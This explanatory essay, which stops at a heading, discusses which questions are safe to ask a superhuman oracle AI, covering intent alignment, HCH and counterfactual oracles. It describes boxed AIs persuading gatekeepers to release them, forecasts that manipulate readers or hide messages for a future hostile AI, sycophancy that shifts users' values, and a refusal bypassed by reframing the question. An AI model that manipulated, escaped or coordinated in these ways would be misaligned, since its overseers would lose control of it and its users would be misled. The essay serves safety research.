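# Humans consulting a superhuman oracle: which questions are safe to ask, and whether screening them is part of alignment

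## The example: a well-meaning person, a powerful oracle and one bad question

In AI safety research, an oracle is an AI that affects the world only by answering questions. Researchers have long discussed building very capable AIs in this form, because an AI that only answers questions seems easier to keep safe than one that acts. Some questions may still be dangerous to ask, and a person who means no harm may ask one.

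The best-known version of the central case comes from Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes on LessWrong. Suppose developers build an AI that behaves exactly as one particular human would, someone who sincerely wants to help a user, H, get what H wants. This human imitation has the person's good will and also their limits. To make it more capable, the developers connect it to a superintelligent oracle. The imitation is not very careful, and it asks the oracle an unsafe question, meaning one that leads to serious harm through the oracle's work, its answer or the way people use the answer. In Dai's case, the harm begins while the oracle is looking for an answer. The oracle starts what Dai calls malign optimization, a capable search for outcomes that the asker does not want, and the world ends.

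Dai did not say what the question was or how the search leads from it to a catastrophe. Dai stipulated that this happens "in most timelines", so in this example careless asking usually ends in catastrophe.

### Why people wanted oracles

According to LessWrong's *Oracle AI*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom first suggested the name. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) gave the idea a long early treatment in *Thinking inside the box*. They worried that a superintelligent system would have great power to steer the future toward goals that might be flawed. Solving that problem in general had proved harder than researchers expected, so they considered a narrower approach, an AI that acts only by answering questions.

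Stuart Armstrong gave the shorter argument in a companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*. He contrasted oracles with "genies", which carry out their owners' wishes, and "sovereigns", which act on goals of their own. An oracle sits in a sealed environment (a "box") without manipulators, and people exchange text with it. That alone rules out many escape routes, since a sealed AI has to go through its keepers, while one with access to a factory has many other ways out. Builders can add further controls, such as limiting answers to "yes", "no" and "undetermined" or checking a random sample of answers after the oracle has given them.

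Armstrong's more interesting argument compares what builders would have to specify for an autonomous AI and for an oracle. Libertarians, communists, Kantians and religious groups would each want an autonomous AI to have most of their own values, which differ between groups and take a long time to describe. But they would all agree that a safe oracle is one that stays in its box and answers accurately. Armstrong measured the difficulty by Kolmogorov complexity (roughly, the length of the shortest full description of a thing) and concluded that safe general AI is many orders of magnitude harder than a safe oracle, though he added that readers need not take the estimate too literally.

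Armstrong did not think that the box was enough. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, had played a boxed AI in five experiments, with human gatekeepers who would collect $10 if they kept him in. In three of them he persuaded the gatekeeper to let him out, and a superintelligent oracle would presumably do better. Armstrong still held that oracles are strictly safer than AIs that are free to act.

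Armstrong's comparison of descriptions leaves out the asker's conduct, though, because the definition on which all the groups agree covers only the machine's. Nothing in Dai's story requires the oracle to leave its box or give a false answer. If some questions are dangerous, a group that has built an oracle to the agreed definition still needs to know which ones, and Armstrong's estimate does not count the length of a description of them. *Thinking inside the box*, which he co-wrote, does discuss which questions may be safe to ask.

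### Trying to help and being able to help

Dai's immediate aim with the oracle was to test a definition of alignment. In *Clarifying "AI Alignment"* (2018), Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, had proposed that an AI is aligned with an operator H when it is trying to do what H wants it to do. He illustrated this with a human assistant who believes that H likes apples and goes to the shop to buy some, when H really prefers oranges. Christiano calls this behaviour aligned because the assistant is trying to do what H wants, despite being wrong about what that is.

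On this definition, alignment is about the assistant's motives. Learning more about H would make the assistant better at its job but no more aligned. Christiano later called this property "intent alignment", for example in a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP. The longer name is clearer because other writers use "alignment" for the whole task of making advanced AI turn out well.

Two details of Christiano's post are relevant to Dai's case. First, he says an aligned assistant can still misunderstand an instruction, overlook a side effect, or build an unaligned AI while trying to build an aligned one. He therefore never claimed that its mistakes are always as minor as buying the wrong fruit. Second, he doesn't count boxing as part of alignment. Boxing, or confining an AI, is a way to cope with the possibility that its preferences differ from its operator's, whereas alignment, as he uses the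 word, means avoiding that difference. An oracle's box is thus a safety measure but not an alignment measure. It is less obvious where a rule about questions would belong.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher who wrote a widely read newsletter on the field, replied to the post with a comment about how to divide the work of building AIs that do what people want. One familiar division is the definition-optimization decomposition: first state the right goal, then build something that pursues it well. In its usual formal version the AI is an expected-utility maximizer, which picks the action *a* that makes

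Σ P(*o* | *a*) · U(*o*)

as large as possible. The sum runs over possible outcomes *o*, P(*o* | *a*) is the probability of an outcome given the action, and U(*o*) is a number for how good the outcome is. The definition half of the work supplies U. The optimization half supplies good probabilities and a reliable search over actions.

Shah read Christiano as offering another division, the motivation-competence decomposition: first make an AI that tries to help, then make it able to help. Shah liked this mainly because it puts the urgent difficulty into one half. An AI that is trying to do what people want will make mistakes, but those mistakes seem much less likely to include human extinction. With the older division, a slight error in U can be ruinous, because a strong optimizer will push toward whatever the faulty U rewards. Shah also pointed out that humans manage the motivation half all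 the time. People can picture someone sincerely trying to help them, but can hardly picture someone who knows how to derive the best possible behaviour for their goals.

Dai offered the example in reply to Shah. If motivation and competence really are separate problems, different teams should be able to solve them, and somebody should be able to combine the results. Dai thought this works for definition and optimization, because a correct utility function U can be put into stronger and stronger maximizers without being changed. But even the best possible solution to motivation, a perfect imitation of a person who wants to help H, has no obvious place to add more competence. One natural attempt is to give the imitation access to a superintelligent oracle, and in Dai's example this destroys the world.

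Dai then asked whether this was a failure of motivation, competence or both, and thought the answer was arguable. The imitation wanted to help throughout. But once the oracle began its search, the human-plus-oracle system as a whole no longer seemed to be trying to do what H wants. Dai expected that under the other division, it would be easy to trace a disaster to either a bad U or a bad optimizer.

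The story also challenges Shah's main reason, because in it a well-meaning agent causes a catastrophe through carelessness. The strength of the challenge depends on how often such mistakes are possible, which a thought experiment cannot show. Shah had already granted one example, an aligned AI that builds an unaligned successor. The phrase "in most timelines" makes catastrophe the typical outcome in the story, but that is an assumption, and careless questions to a real oracle might not lead to catastrophe so reliably.

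### HCH and iterated amplification

Pairing a person of modest ability with a powerful oracle is close to the design at the centre of Christiano's own research, as Dai pointed out later in the same exchange, so the example is less contrived than it may sound.

The ideal form of that design is HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", which Christiano described in *Humans Consulting HCH* (2018, first published in 2016). A man named Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, without limit. The chain ends if Hugh answers the easy questions himself and breaks the hard ones into smaller parts. If he passes every question on unchanged, the chain never produces an answer, and Christiano accepted that HCH then has no unique definition.

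In the comments, someone asked Christiano about a version with ten levels, in which each person thinks for one day and may ask the level below ten questions. Such a tree contains about 1.1 billion person-days of thought, or some three million person-years. He guessed that it could get roughly from no calculus to general relativity, at least if the people in it could also pass pointers to one another, but said that most people were less optimistic.

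Nobody can run HCH, but developers can try to approximate it by training an AI through iterated amplification, which Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) set out in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*. A human, H, receives a question and thinks of a useful subquestion, which the current AI, X, answers. After several rounds, H combines the subanswers into an answer to the original question, and X learns to predict what H would answer with X's help. At first X answers at random, so H is effectively working alone. As X learns to answer simple questions, H can use its help to answer slightly harder ones, and X then learns those too. If all goes well, the final AI approximates an enormous team of copies of H.

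Christiano and colleagues tried this on five toy problems, such as finding the distance between two points in a network of 64, with a hand-written program in the human's place. X learned the tasks almost as quickly as a system that trained directly on correct answers. These runs show that the training loop can be stable. The researchers acknowledge that the runs are not evidence about whether humans can break up real problems. The runs also did not test what happens when the asker chooses a bad subquestion.

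*An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes amplification as a procedure in which a human answers a question with access to a model. If the model is superhuman, this is a human consulting an oracle, as in Dai's case. Christiano and colleagues leave it to the system's designer to decide beforehand which questions the AI will train on. They wanted the range of questions to be broad enough to include every subquestion that might come up. A designer worried about unsafe questions would have a reason to narrow it.

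Each copy in HCH is Hugh again, with Hugh's good will, while Dai's oracle is a separate and much more powerful system whose inner workings the story leaves open. Dai still worried that a Hugh with too little understanding could also set his copies to work on something that H would not want.

### Neither misuse nor a hostile machine

This problem is easy to confuse with misuse. Armstrong noted that owners could use an oracle in selfish or destructive ways, and a person who asks for a weapon in order to use it poses that kind of danger. Controlling who may ask would help with misuse, but not in Dai's case, where the asker means well and would be horrified by the result.

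An oracle might also work against its keepers whatever they ask, using even a question about tomorrow's weather to try to persuade them to let it out. People who have such an oracle should not consult it at all, and screening their questions would not help because none would be safe. Dai's case requires an oracle that is safe to ask some questions but not others, so that a more careful asker could have got useful answers and the world would have survived.

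In practice it may be hard to know which of these machines one has. An oracle with its own aims might answer honestly for years while it waits for the one question that gives it an opening, and until then its users would see the same thing as users of Dai's oracle. Checking answers at random, as Armstrong suggested, is a weak guard against rare triggers. If one question in a million triggers harm, a random check of a thousand answers has about a one in a thousand chance of including it, and the harm may be done before the check.

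The obvious response to Dai's story is question screening, which means deciding before use which questions anyone may put to the oracle. Dai raised it too, asking Shah to suppose that AI safety researchers had worked out ahead of time which kinds of question would not set off malign optimization. Dai asked whether that work would be part of the solution to intent alignment for the imitation and the oracle together. Shah and Christiano at first gave different answers. There are two questions to settle. The more practical one, which lies behind their disagreement, is whether anyone can identify the safe questions beforehand. The other is whether doing so would solve part of the alignment problem or only teach a well-meaning asker to ask more competently.

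## How an innocent question can lead to harm

To sort safe questions from unsafe ones, people need some idea of how a question does harm, which Dai's story doesn't explain. Dai and other writers have since described at least five ways it could happen. The asker means well in all of them, but they differ in who made the mistake, if anyone did. The remedy depends on this, because a careless asker needs better habits or a rule, while a faulty oracle has to be rebuilt.

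Here the oracle is at fault if it gives a false or misleading answer, or if it picks between true answers for reasons the asker would reject. The asker is at fault if a careful person with the same knowledge would have seen the danger and asked something else.

### A question that hands the oracle a flawed goal

Later in their exchange, Dai gave Shah a fuller example, this time set in HCH, the idealized tree of human copies. The person at the top wants to help a user but does not understand the job very well. They ask the copies below, "What is a good approximation of the user's utility function?" They then ask which action would maximize expected utility according to that function. Neither question sounds reckless, since a good adviser might also find out what the client wants and then look for the best way to get it.

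An innocent question can lead to harm when a user asks the oracle for an approximation of what they value and then maximizes it. Suppose the user cares about ten things, such as health, friendship and free time, and has 100 units of effort to divide among them. Suppose also that none of the ten can replace another, so the value of the user's life is the ten amounts multiplied together. The best split is ten units each. If the approximation gets nine of the ten exactly right but leaves out friendship, maximizing it puts all the effort into the other nine, which reduces the value of the user's life to zero.

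If the user moves one unit from friendship and spreads it over the other nine, the approximation shows a gain of about 10 percent, while the true value falls by about 0.6 percent, which hardly anyone would notice. If the user moves five units, the approximation shows a gain of 63 percent and the true value falls by 19 percent. Moving all ten units maximizes the approximation and reduces the true value to zero. The approximation has the same error in all three cases, and the loss grows only because the user optimizes it further.

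A powerful search also tends to find whatever mistakes the approximation contains. Suppose the approximation badly overrates one plan in a million. A person who compares ten plans will almost certainly never encounter one of these, but an oracle that compares a billion will encounter about a thousand and rank them near the top. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (Mattsson, Berker and colleagues, 2026) cites two theoretical studies of the general problem, by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) and by Neth (2026). In these studies' models, trade-offs between goods lead an optimizer to minimize whatever goods nobody can measure.

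The two questions match the two halves of the definition-optimization decomposition, which Shah had hoped to move away from. The asker has good motives but has recreated this older design by asking reasonable questions. Dai attributed this to incompetence, particularly a poor understanding of corrigibility, an AI's readiness to let people correct it. Dai added that further incompetence lower down the tree could lead copies to pursue conflicting subgoals.

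The asker is at fault in this case. Both answers were accurate, since the approximation was good and the plan does maximize it. A more careful person could have asked where the approximation was likely to go wrong, or asked for a few modest plans and what the user might dislike about each.

Somebody also has to carry out the plan, unless the oracle can act while it works, as AI agents can. A reader would probably reject a plan that openly abolished friendship, but a superhuman oracle is more likely to produce one that does so through a thousand pages of sensible-looking steps, which would be much harder to catch.

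### A forecast that makes itself true

Consider the question "Will there be a run on this bank next week?" Banks lend out most of their deposits, so they cannot repay everyone at once. Suppose this one has enough cash to pay 30 percent of its depositors, 2 percent withdraw their money in a normal week, and all the depositors read and trust the oracle's forecast.

If the oracle forecasts that 2 percent of people will withdraw their money, nobody has a reason to hurry, and 2 percent withdraw. If it forecasts 95 percent, people see that the cash will run out and rush to be first, so 95 percent withdraw. Either forecast would be correct. A forecast of 50 percent would be wrong, because it would also start a rush, and 95 percent would withdraw.

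Armstrong calls such a forecast self-confirming: it comes true once people know about it. If *p* is the forecast and *f*(*p*) is what happens after people have read it, a self-confirming forecast is one for which

*f*(*p*) = *p*.

In the bank example, *f*(*p*) is 2 percent for every forecast up to 30 percent and 95 percent for every forecast above that, so the equation has two solutions, 2 percent and 95 percent. The bank's accounts are the same in both cases. A scoring system that rewards accuracy gives both forecasts full marks, so it gives the oracle no reason to choose one over the other.

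*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) gives a similar example, in which a respected question-answering system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week and investors lose confidence because of the prediction. The paper represents the case as a diagram with arrows from causes to effects, including the system's answer and its reward. According to a theorem in the paper, the system can gain from influencing some part of the world if a chain of arrows leads from that part to the reward, even after we delete the information the system does not need for its decision. Here the reward depends on whether the answer matches the world, so an arrow runs from the world to the reward. People also read the answer and react to it, so another arrow runs from the answer to the world. The system therefore has both a reason to influence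 events and a way to do so. The theorem shows that a diagram of this shape allows such an incentive, but how strong the incentive is in a real system depends on the details.

Accuracy can also favour the worse outcome. Suppose a forecast of calm is right in 97 weeks out of 100, since a rumour can always start a run, while a forecast of a run is right in 99. An oracle rewarded only for accuracy would do better by forecasting a run every week. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) raises this worry because highly predictable worlds are not usually good ones; dead people, for example, are easier to predict than live ones. *Underspecification of Oracle AI* adds that an oracle's attempts to make the world more predictable can be very dangerous even if they never reach a self-confirming forecast.

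A self-confirming forecast can be far from what would have happened without a forecast. In Armstrong's example, a donor has written a cheque for £1 million and can give up to £2 million. The donor asks for a prediction of the gift and then gives £1 less than the prediction, so the only accurate prediction is zero. If the donor gives £1 more than the prediction instead, the only accurate prediction is £2 million. The original cheque makes no difference in either case. If the donor adds £1 but gives nothing to anyone who predicts more than £1,999,999, no prediction is accurate. Accepting predictions that are within £1 does not help much, because every amount from zero to £2 million then counts as correct in the first two versions.

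Forecasts can also prevent what they predict. If the bank's regulator reads the forecast of a run and guarantees all deposits that afternoon, the run may never happen. Levmore (2026), in *Capital Markets and Oracles*, considers how likely this is when an oracle has real influence on a financial market.

Armstrong conceded that real donors are rarely so perverse. A forecast should usually change the outcome only slightly, and the forecasts that do tip events, for instance in politics, tend to concern matters that were already finely balanced. Armstrong was more worried about forecasts that suggest a new course of action. Suppose the owner of a company that makes £100,000 a year in profit asks an AI to predict next year's profit. If the forecast is zero, the owner may assume that some disaster is coming and close the company, which makes the forecast true. If the forecast is £10 million, the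 owner may cancel everything except the one wild project that could earn so much.

Armstrong's strangest case is a profit forecast of £192,116,518,914.20. Its digits spell SUPERINT when read as positions in the alphabet. The owner responds by building a superintelligence, which then makes the profit match the forecast. The forecasting AI need not be hostile, only clever enough to notice that giving this number would make it come true. Armstrong thought that a simple predictor would probably never find such an answer, but feared that one might gradually learn to influence its readers through ordinary forecasts.

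It is hard to say whether a real system would take its own influence into account. Hubinger and colleagues point out that when a model is trained on old records, the data contains no cases where its own forecasts changed anything. Training therefore neither encourages nor discourages reasoning about the model's effect on readers, and its later behavior depends on how it generalizes.

Readers cannot easily protect themselves either. Every depositor would prefer no bank run, but anyone who expects one is better off withdrawing. Hubinger and colleagues make the same point about people who hear that a share price will fall.

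Answers that affect events can be useful, as when a flood warning lets people leave. In the bank case, though, the asker wanted to learn a fact about next week and got an outcome that the oracle had in effect selected. Neither side is at fault if the oracle landed on "run" by accident, but if it chose "run" because runs are easier to predict, the oracle and whoever designed its reward are at fault. Some oracle designs aim to remove this influence altogether, and whether they succeed affects the strength of the case for deciding in advance which questions are safe.

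### A request for text that a hostile AI might have written

Developers first train a language model to predict how a piece of text continues. One way to get an answer from it is to describe a document that would contain the answer and let the model write that document. Hubinger and colleagues treat powerful language models as predictors of this kind and consider what happens when someone asks for something very valuable. Their main example amounts to asking, "What would a full solution to the AI alignment problem say?"

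In the first test, GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model of the time, received the title "A full solution to the AI alignment problem" and wrote that there was no single solution. When the same title was presented as a technical report from ARC, an alignment research organisation, the model announced a full solution and began to describe it. This was not a real solution, but the experiment shows that the model's answer depended on the apparent author, and the danger comes from this dependence.

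Suppose people ask a superhuman predictor for the text of a full solution to alignment published within the next year. It estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that human researchers will publish one by then, and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a hostile superintelligence will exist and publish a fake one to manipulate its readers. Both are unlikely, but the request assumes that the document exists. Given that it exists, the odds are ten to one that the hostile AI wrote it, or about 91 percent. An accurate predictor will then most likely produce its best guess at what that AI would write.

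Hubinger and colleagues give a general rule based on how unlikely the requested document is. A sufficiently capable hostile AI could fake almost any document, so if the requested text is less likely than the existence of such an AI, the predictor should on average expect the AI to be the author. A request for next week's weather report avoids this problem because weather reports have a much more ordinary explanation. The same reasoning applies to chess. In 1990 an exceptionally strong game would almost certainly have been played by exceptional humans, but by 2022 it would almost certainly have come from a computer.

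This can be dangerous even if the predictor is not superintelligent. Hubinger and colleagues compare the predictor to a human researcher trying as hard as possible to say what a hostile superintelligence would say. Nobody should take that person's advice, and Hubinger's group thinks that hundreds of such people could threaten humanity's survival. In most of its analysis, the group assumes that reading such a text is always fatal. This is deliberately cautious, since a weak model's imitation of a brilliant manipulator might be quite poor.

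Asking many times increases the risk. If each request has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of producing hostile text, the asker should expect about one hostile text per thousand requests. The risk does not add up this way if the model's predictions already reflect whether hostile AIs are likely and only the asker is unsure. In that case, the requests will tend to be all safe or all unsafe.

In 2019 Armstrong analyzed a related danger that a commenter had raised about his counterfactual oracle design, which earns reward only when no human sees its answer. Suppose the oracle must forecast some number two days ahead, and a hostile AI will take over the world after one day. If nobody reads the forecast, the hostile AI can control the number and make the forecast come true, which gives the oracle its reward. The hostile AI might do this only if the forecast contains a message, perhaps in the last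 few digits, that would persuade human readers to start a hostile AI sooner. The two systems never have to communicate, because the oracle only has to work out that a future AI would reward it for such a message.

A second oracle, started a day earlier, could relay the message further back, and Armstrong called the result a bucket chain. A lot has to go wrong for this to happen. The forecasts have to overlap in time, and the hostile AI has to be willing to sacrifice something in the world where nobody read the message to help an AI in the world where somebody did. Dai noted that this willingness depends on how the AI makes decisions. Armstrong also thought a chain could only speed up a hostile AI that would have existed anyway, though he allowed that several oracles able to cooperate might create one from nothing. Hubinger and colleagues' version seems more worrying because it needs only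 an accurate predictor and a sufficiently ambitious request.

*Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a 2025 argument by Hubinger about emergent misalignment, in which a model that learns one kind of bad behaviour begins to behave badly in many other ways. Hubinger linked this to the personas that a model has learned from text, and thought the problem could become far worse once models begin to think of themselves as superhuman AIs. Much of what people have written about such AIs is about how they turn on humanity, so a model that answers by predicting what a superhuman AI would say might give a hostile AI's answer, even if nobody has requested a document from the future.

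Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested part of this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* by training language models with 6.9 billion parameters, small by current standards, on text with different amounts of discussion about AI behaviour. Extra documents about misaligned AI made the models behave noticeably worse, while extra documents about well-behaved AI cut their misalignment scores from 45 percent to 9 percent. Later training to make the models helpful weakened these effects but did not remove them. The results support the claim that models take on some of what they read about AI, but they do not show that any model would produce a text able to manipulate a careful reader.

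It is also unclear how well the idea of a pure predictor fits modern assistants, because developers train them further with reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers rather than likely ones. Hubinger and colleagues were already unsure in 2023 whether their framework covered such models.

In Hubinger and colleagues' case, neither the oracle nor the asker is clearly at fault, because the oracle made a good prediction and the asker wanted something useful. A very careful asker would have asked for less, which is one of the researchers' suggestions, but would have needed to know roughly where the limit lay. Armstrong's oracle is at fault because it chooses its answer to collect a reward from a hostile AI.

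### A true answer to an incomplete question

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, gave the best-known example in *The Fusion Power Generator Scenario* (2020). A person asks a future language model, GPT-N, to design a cheap and simple fusion power generator that they can build in a garage. The design works, they put the plans online, and soon people everywhere have cheap, clean power. But the person never asked whether someone could easily turn the design into a bomb, and GPT-N would have said yes if asked. Before long, anyone can build a thermonuclear weapon at home.

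The harm comes from the gap between what the person asked and what they needed to know, even though the answer contains nothing false and the oracle has no hidden aim. Publication makes the harm permanent, because nobody can take back a design once others have copied it. Wentworth argued that people don't fully understand what they want and lack the mental capacity to foresee the effects of large changes. Their mistakes usually lose them some time or money, but with a powerful oracle they can make big changes that they cannot undo. He concluded that a system is not safe if its safety depends on a human asking the right questions, and he applied this to HCH and iterated amplification as well.

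Shah objected that this seemed to make only the obvious point that no tool can be guaranteed never to cause harm. It is unsafe to give a baby a knife, but that is not an argument against knives. He thought the usual argument for AI tools was that they do not work against their users, which would avoid one important class of risks even if accidents could still happen.

Wentworth replied with a story about an aircraft, possibly the B-52 bomber, that had identical levers for the flaps and the landing gear, side by side. Pilots kept retracting the landing gear as they came in to land, until someone put a small rubber wheel on the landing gear lever. He blamed the design rather than the pilots, since with identical levers some pilot would eventually pull the wrong one. If the designers of an AI handle a danger themselves, they risk a mistake once, but if they leave it to the users, there is a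 risk every time anyone uses the system, and some of those uses will go wrong.

Shah understood the argument better after that but still found it too strong. Accident rates have fallen for centuries as people have learned how accidents happen, and programmers already use tools that catch their mistakes. If the risk on each use keeps falling fast enough, the total number of bad outcomes could stay small no matter how long people use the system. He accepted that AI would eventually have to do most of the safety work, but thought this might come well after advanced AI arrived.

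The disagreement depends on whether people would get enough chances to learn. Shah's pattern fits accidents small enough to survive and study. In the fusion scenario, one published design would be enough to cause the harm, and people would learn of the danger too late. But whether such mistakes are inevitable, as Wentworth claimed, depends on how many useful designs hide a danger of that size, and he gave no estimate.

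One reader thought the example was about access to dangerous technology, so the solution would be tighter control over models and their capabilities. Another doubted that the design was the main obstacle to building a bomb, since a truck driver had already used public sources to build a replica of the first atomic bomb used in war. Getting the nuclear material is much harder. This objection is fair for bombs but weaker for technologies whose ingredients are easy to buy.

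A further comment on the scenario supposes that the easiest fusion design could become a bomb, and that 99 out of 100 people who discovered it would realize this and keep quiet. The only published article would then come from the hundredth, who hadn't noticed the danger. A model that predicts what a published fusion design looks like would write as that person would, and so wouldn't mention the danger.

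Asking the follow-up question may not fix all this, because public answers can also help the wrong people. In an example from Mattsson and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5, a model made by Anthropic, refused to suggest ways to make a coworker unhappy. When the user claimed to be the coworker's target and asked what tactics to expect, it listed several. Someone who wants to upset a coworker can therefore get the tactics by asking the second way.

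They then studied whether this problem is unavoidable, using a game between a defender and an attacker in which one side's gain is always the other's loss. An AI gives advice that both can read. Finding the attacker's best strategy from scratch can be too hard for a player with limited computing power. But anyone who knows the defender's best strategy can work out the attacker's by solving a set of linear equations, which is believed to be much easier. It follows that advice cannot meet all three of these conditions:

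- it always lets the defender find their best strategy;
- it leaves the attacker unable to find theirs in at least one game;
- it is the same for everyone, because the AI cannot tell who is reading.

An AI can help the defender by leaving out the right information. In one of the paper's games, about limited information, an AI that reveals everything leaves the defender with an average payoff of 1/2, the same as with no advice. If it reveals the situation only in the cases that favour the defender, the average rises to 3/4 and the attacker gains nothing. The AI has to choose what to omit, since the asker does not know what there is to leave out. The model also describes a direct conflict between two players, which does not fit fusion power, since most people who build the generator would only want electricity.

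Neither the oracle nor the people asking are at fault in Wentworth's scenario. The oracle answered truthfully. The bomb question looks obvious afterwards, but Wentworth chose an example that readers would understand. With an invention beyond human understanding, even careful askers might not know which question they had missed. Wentworth blamed the design of the system.

### An answer that changes the asker

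An answer can also change what the asker wants or believes, so that they no longer recognize the result as harm. In the other four routes, the asker's wishes stay the same and the world goes wrong. A thoughtful answer to "Was I right to stop speaking to my brother?" could help, but a flattering or merely persuasive one could settle the matter in the asker's mind and slightly change their view of what they owe their family. They would then bring that changed view to their next question.

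Dai argued in the 2018 discussion that this could happen even with an AI that is trying to help. Machine-learning systems often fail on inputs unlike those they learned from, and people can construct adversarial examples, inputs that make them fail badly. Dai saw no reason to expect human values to be more robust. AIs might give people so much power, so quickly, that their moral development could not keep up. They might also offer new pleasures that some part of human motivation cannot resist, like stronger versions of video-game or social-media addiction. An AI that searches for ways to make the world better for people could in effect be searching for situations where human judgment fails. And if people ask for moral or philosophical arguments, an AI that is trying to help could produce some that are "wrong but extremely persuasive".

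Dai admitted that new technologies would cause some of these problems even without AI, but worried that AI would bring them faster than people could learn to handle them.

Harm from an answer that changes the asker's values is harder to catch than other harms. A person can refuse to carry out a bad plan because they still have the values that lead them to judge it bad. If the answer has changed those values, their later approval is no longer good evidence that the answer was right. Training that rewards answers people like can make this worse, since people like to hear that they were right.

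There is now some evidence that ordinary chatbots have effects of this kind. Myra Cheng and colleagues, in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), compared 11 leading models with human advisers and found that the models endorsed users' actions about 50 percent more often, even when the user described manipulating or deceiving somebody. The researchers then ran two experiments with a total of 1,604 participants. In one, people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot. Participants who got flattering replies became more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to take steps to repair the relationship. They also rated those replies as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

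The experiments show that the replies caused the change, at least in the short term. They measured what people said after a brief exchange, and many might have reconsidered a week later.

In Anthropic's study *Who's in Charge?* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues analysed 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations for "disempowerment potential", meaning signs that a conversation could leave the user with distorted beliefs about reality, value judgments that were not really their own, or actions out of line with their values. An AI model classified the transcripts so that researchers did not have to read private conversations. Severe potential appeared in about 1 in 1,300 conversations for beliefs, 1 in 2,100 for value judgments and 1 in 6,000 for actions. Conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and about health and wellness, had some of the highest rates.

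These rates are low, but a service with 100 million conversations a day would have nearly 50,000 severe cases daily in the value-judgment category alone. Users also tended to rate the risky conversations more highly than others, which fits what Cheng and colleagues found. The share of risky conversations grew over the period that Sharma and colleagues examined. Their study measured potential for harm in transcripts from one company's product. It did not track what happened to users afterward, and some may have been set in their views before the conversation.

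Both studies concern chatbots that mostly agree with their users. Dai's worry about a superhuman oracle that talks people into a mistaken moral view goes well beyond that, and neither study tests it. The studies do show that people's judgment can shift after ordinary advice, and that the people affected often like the advice.

When an innocent question leads to harm because the answer was misleading, the oracle is at fault, even if nobody built it to mislead. Flattery misleads, and so does a persuasive argument for a false conclusion. The asker contributes mostly by preferring such answers, a preference few people can avoid entirely.

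| Route | Example question | How the harm happens | Who is at fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed goal | "What action would maximize this approximation of the user's utility function?" | A strong search exploits small errors in the approximation | The asker |
| Self-confirming forecast | "Will there be a run on this bank next week?" | Several forecasts would come true if published, and the oracle gives a harmful one | Neither if by accident; the oracle if it prefers predictable outcomes |
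| Hostile author | "What would a full solution to the AI alignment problem say?" | The likeliest author of such a text is a hostile AI, so the oracle imitates one | Neither; the oracle if it is seeking a reward from that AI |
| Missing question | "How can I build a cheap fusion generator?" | The answer is true but leaves out a danger the asker did not think of | Neither |
| Changed asker | "Was I right to stop speaking to my brother?" | The answer shifts the values or beliefs by which the asker would judge it | The oracle |

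## The view that safe questions can be specified in advance

*Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) suggests sorting questions by form, according to whether a machine could grade the answer or how many different answers the oracle could give. The main attraction of this approach is that an operator can check a question against such rules without knowing what danger it might hide. Sorting by subject would work badly, because a dangerous question might be about something as ordinary as next year's profits or a quarrel with a brother.

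Armstrong and O'Rourke assumed the worst about the oracle, arguing that a design that works in that case should work for weaker oracles too. In their model the oracle is arbitrarily intelligent, at least one of its possible answers would lead people to let it out of its box, and getting out brings the highest possible reward. Without safeguards, it gives that answer whatever the question. But it cares only about reward, so its builders can change its behaviour by changing when it receives the reward. The rules about questions therefore come with changes to the oracle's design.

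### Grading only the answers that nobody reads

If the operators switch the oracle off as soon as it has answered, before anyone reads the answer, it can no longer gain by persuading its readers. But it also gains nothing by being right, so its answers are probably useless. The counterfactual oracle avoids this problem with a rare random event called an erasure.

Each question begins an episode, which ends when the oracle gets its reward. In most episodes no erasure happens, the oracle gets zero reward, and people read the answer only after the operators have shut the oracle down. In a small share of episodes an erasure happens and nobody ever reads the answer. An automatic system waits for the outcome, compares the answer with it, and rewards the oracle for accuracy. Everitt and colleagues checked the design with their causal diagrams and found that whenever the oracle has an incentive to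 influence the world, it lacks the ability.

In symbols, the reward is

*R* = *I*<sub>*E*</sub> · *S*(*F*, *o*),

where *o* is the oracle's answer, *F* is the true value of whatever the question is about, and *I*<sub>*E*</sub> is 1 if the erasure *E* happens and 0 if it does not. *S* is a proper scoring rule, which means that the oracle gets its highest average score by reporting the value it really expects. Armstrong and O'Rourke used the family

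*S*(*F*, *o*) = *g*(*o*) + (*F* − *o*) · *g*′(*o*),

which has this property for any smooth curve *g* that bends upward everywhere. With *g*(*o*) = *o*², the score is 2*Fo* − *o*².

Suppose the oracle thinks a company's profit is equally likely to be 4 or 8, so it expects 6 on average. A forecast of 6 earns an average score of 36. A forecast of 5 or 7 earns 35, and a forecast of 8 earns 32. More generally, if the oracle expects the value *m*, a forecast of *o* earns an average score of *m*² − (*o* − *m*)², which is highest when *o* = *m*.

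Episodes without an erasure always pay zero, so only the erased ones affect which answer is best. The oracle does best by reporting E(*F* | *E*), the value it expects *F* to have given that nobody reads the answer. (The upright E stands for an expected value and the italic *E* for the erasure.) Making erasures rarer shrinks the reward for every answer in the same proportion, so the best answer stays the same. And because nobody reads *o* in an erasure, *o* cannot change *F* there:

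E(*F* | *E*, *o*) = E(*F* | *E*) for every answer *o*.

This prevents the oracle from choosing among self-confirming forecasts. In the bank example, it has to forecast 2 percent, the share of depositors who withdraw their money when there is no forecast.

Christiano asked whether the design needed a reward at all. Armstrong (2019) argues in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions* that it does not. A system that only predicts the next item in a sequence can do the same job if it always predicts as though an erasure were about to happen.

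### Which questions this allows

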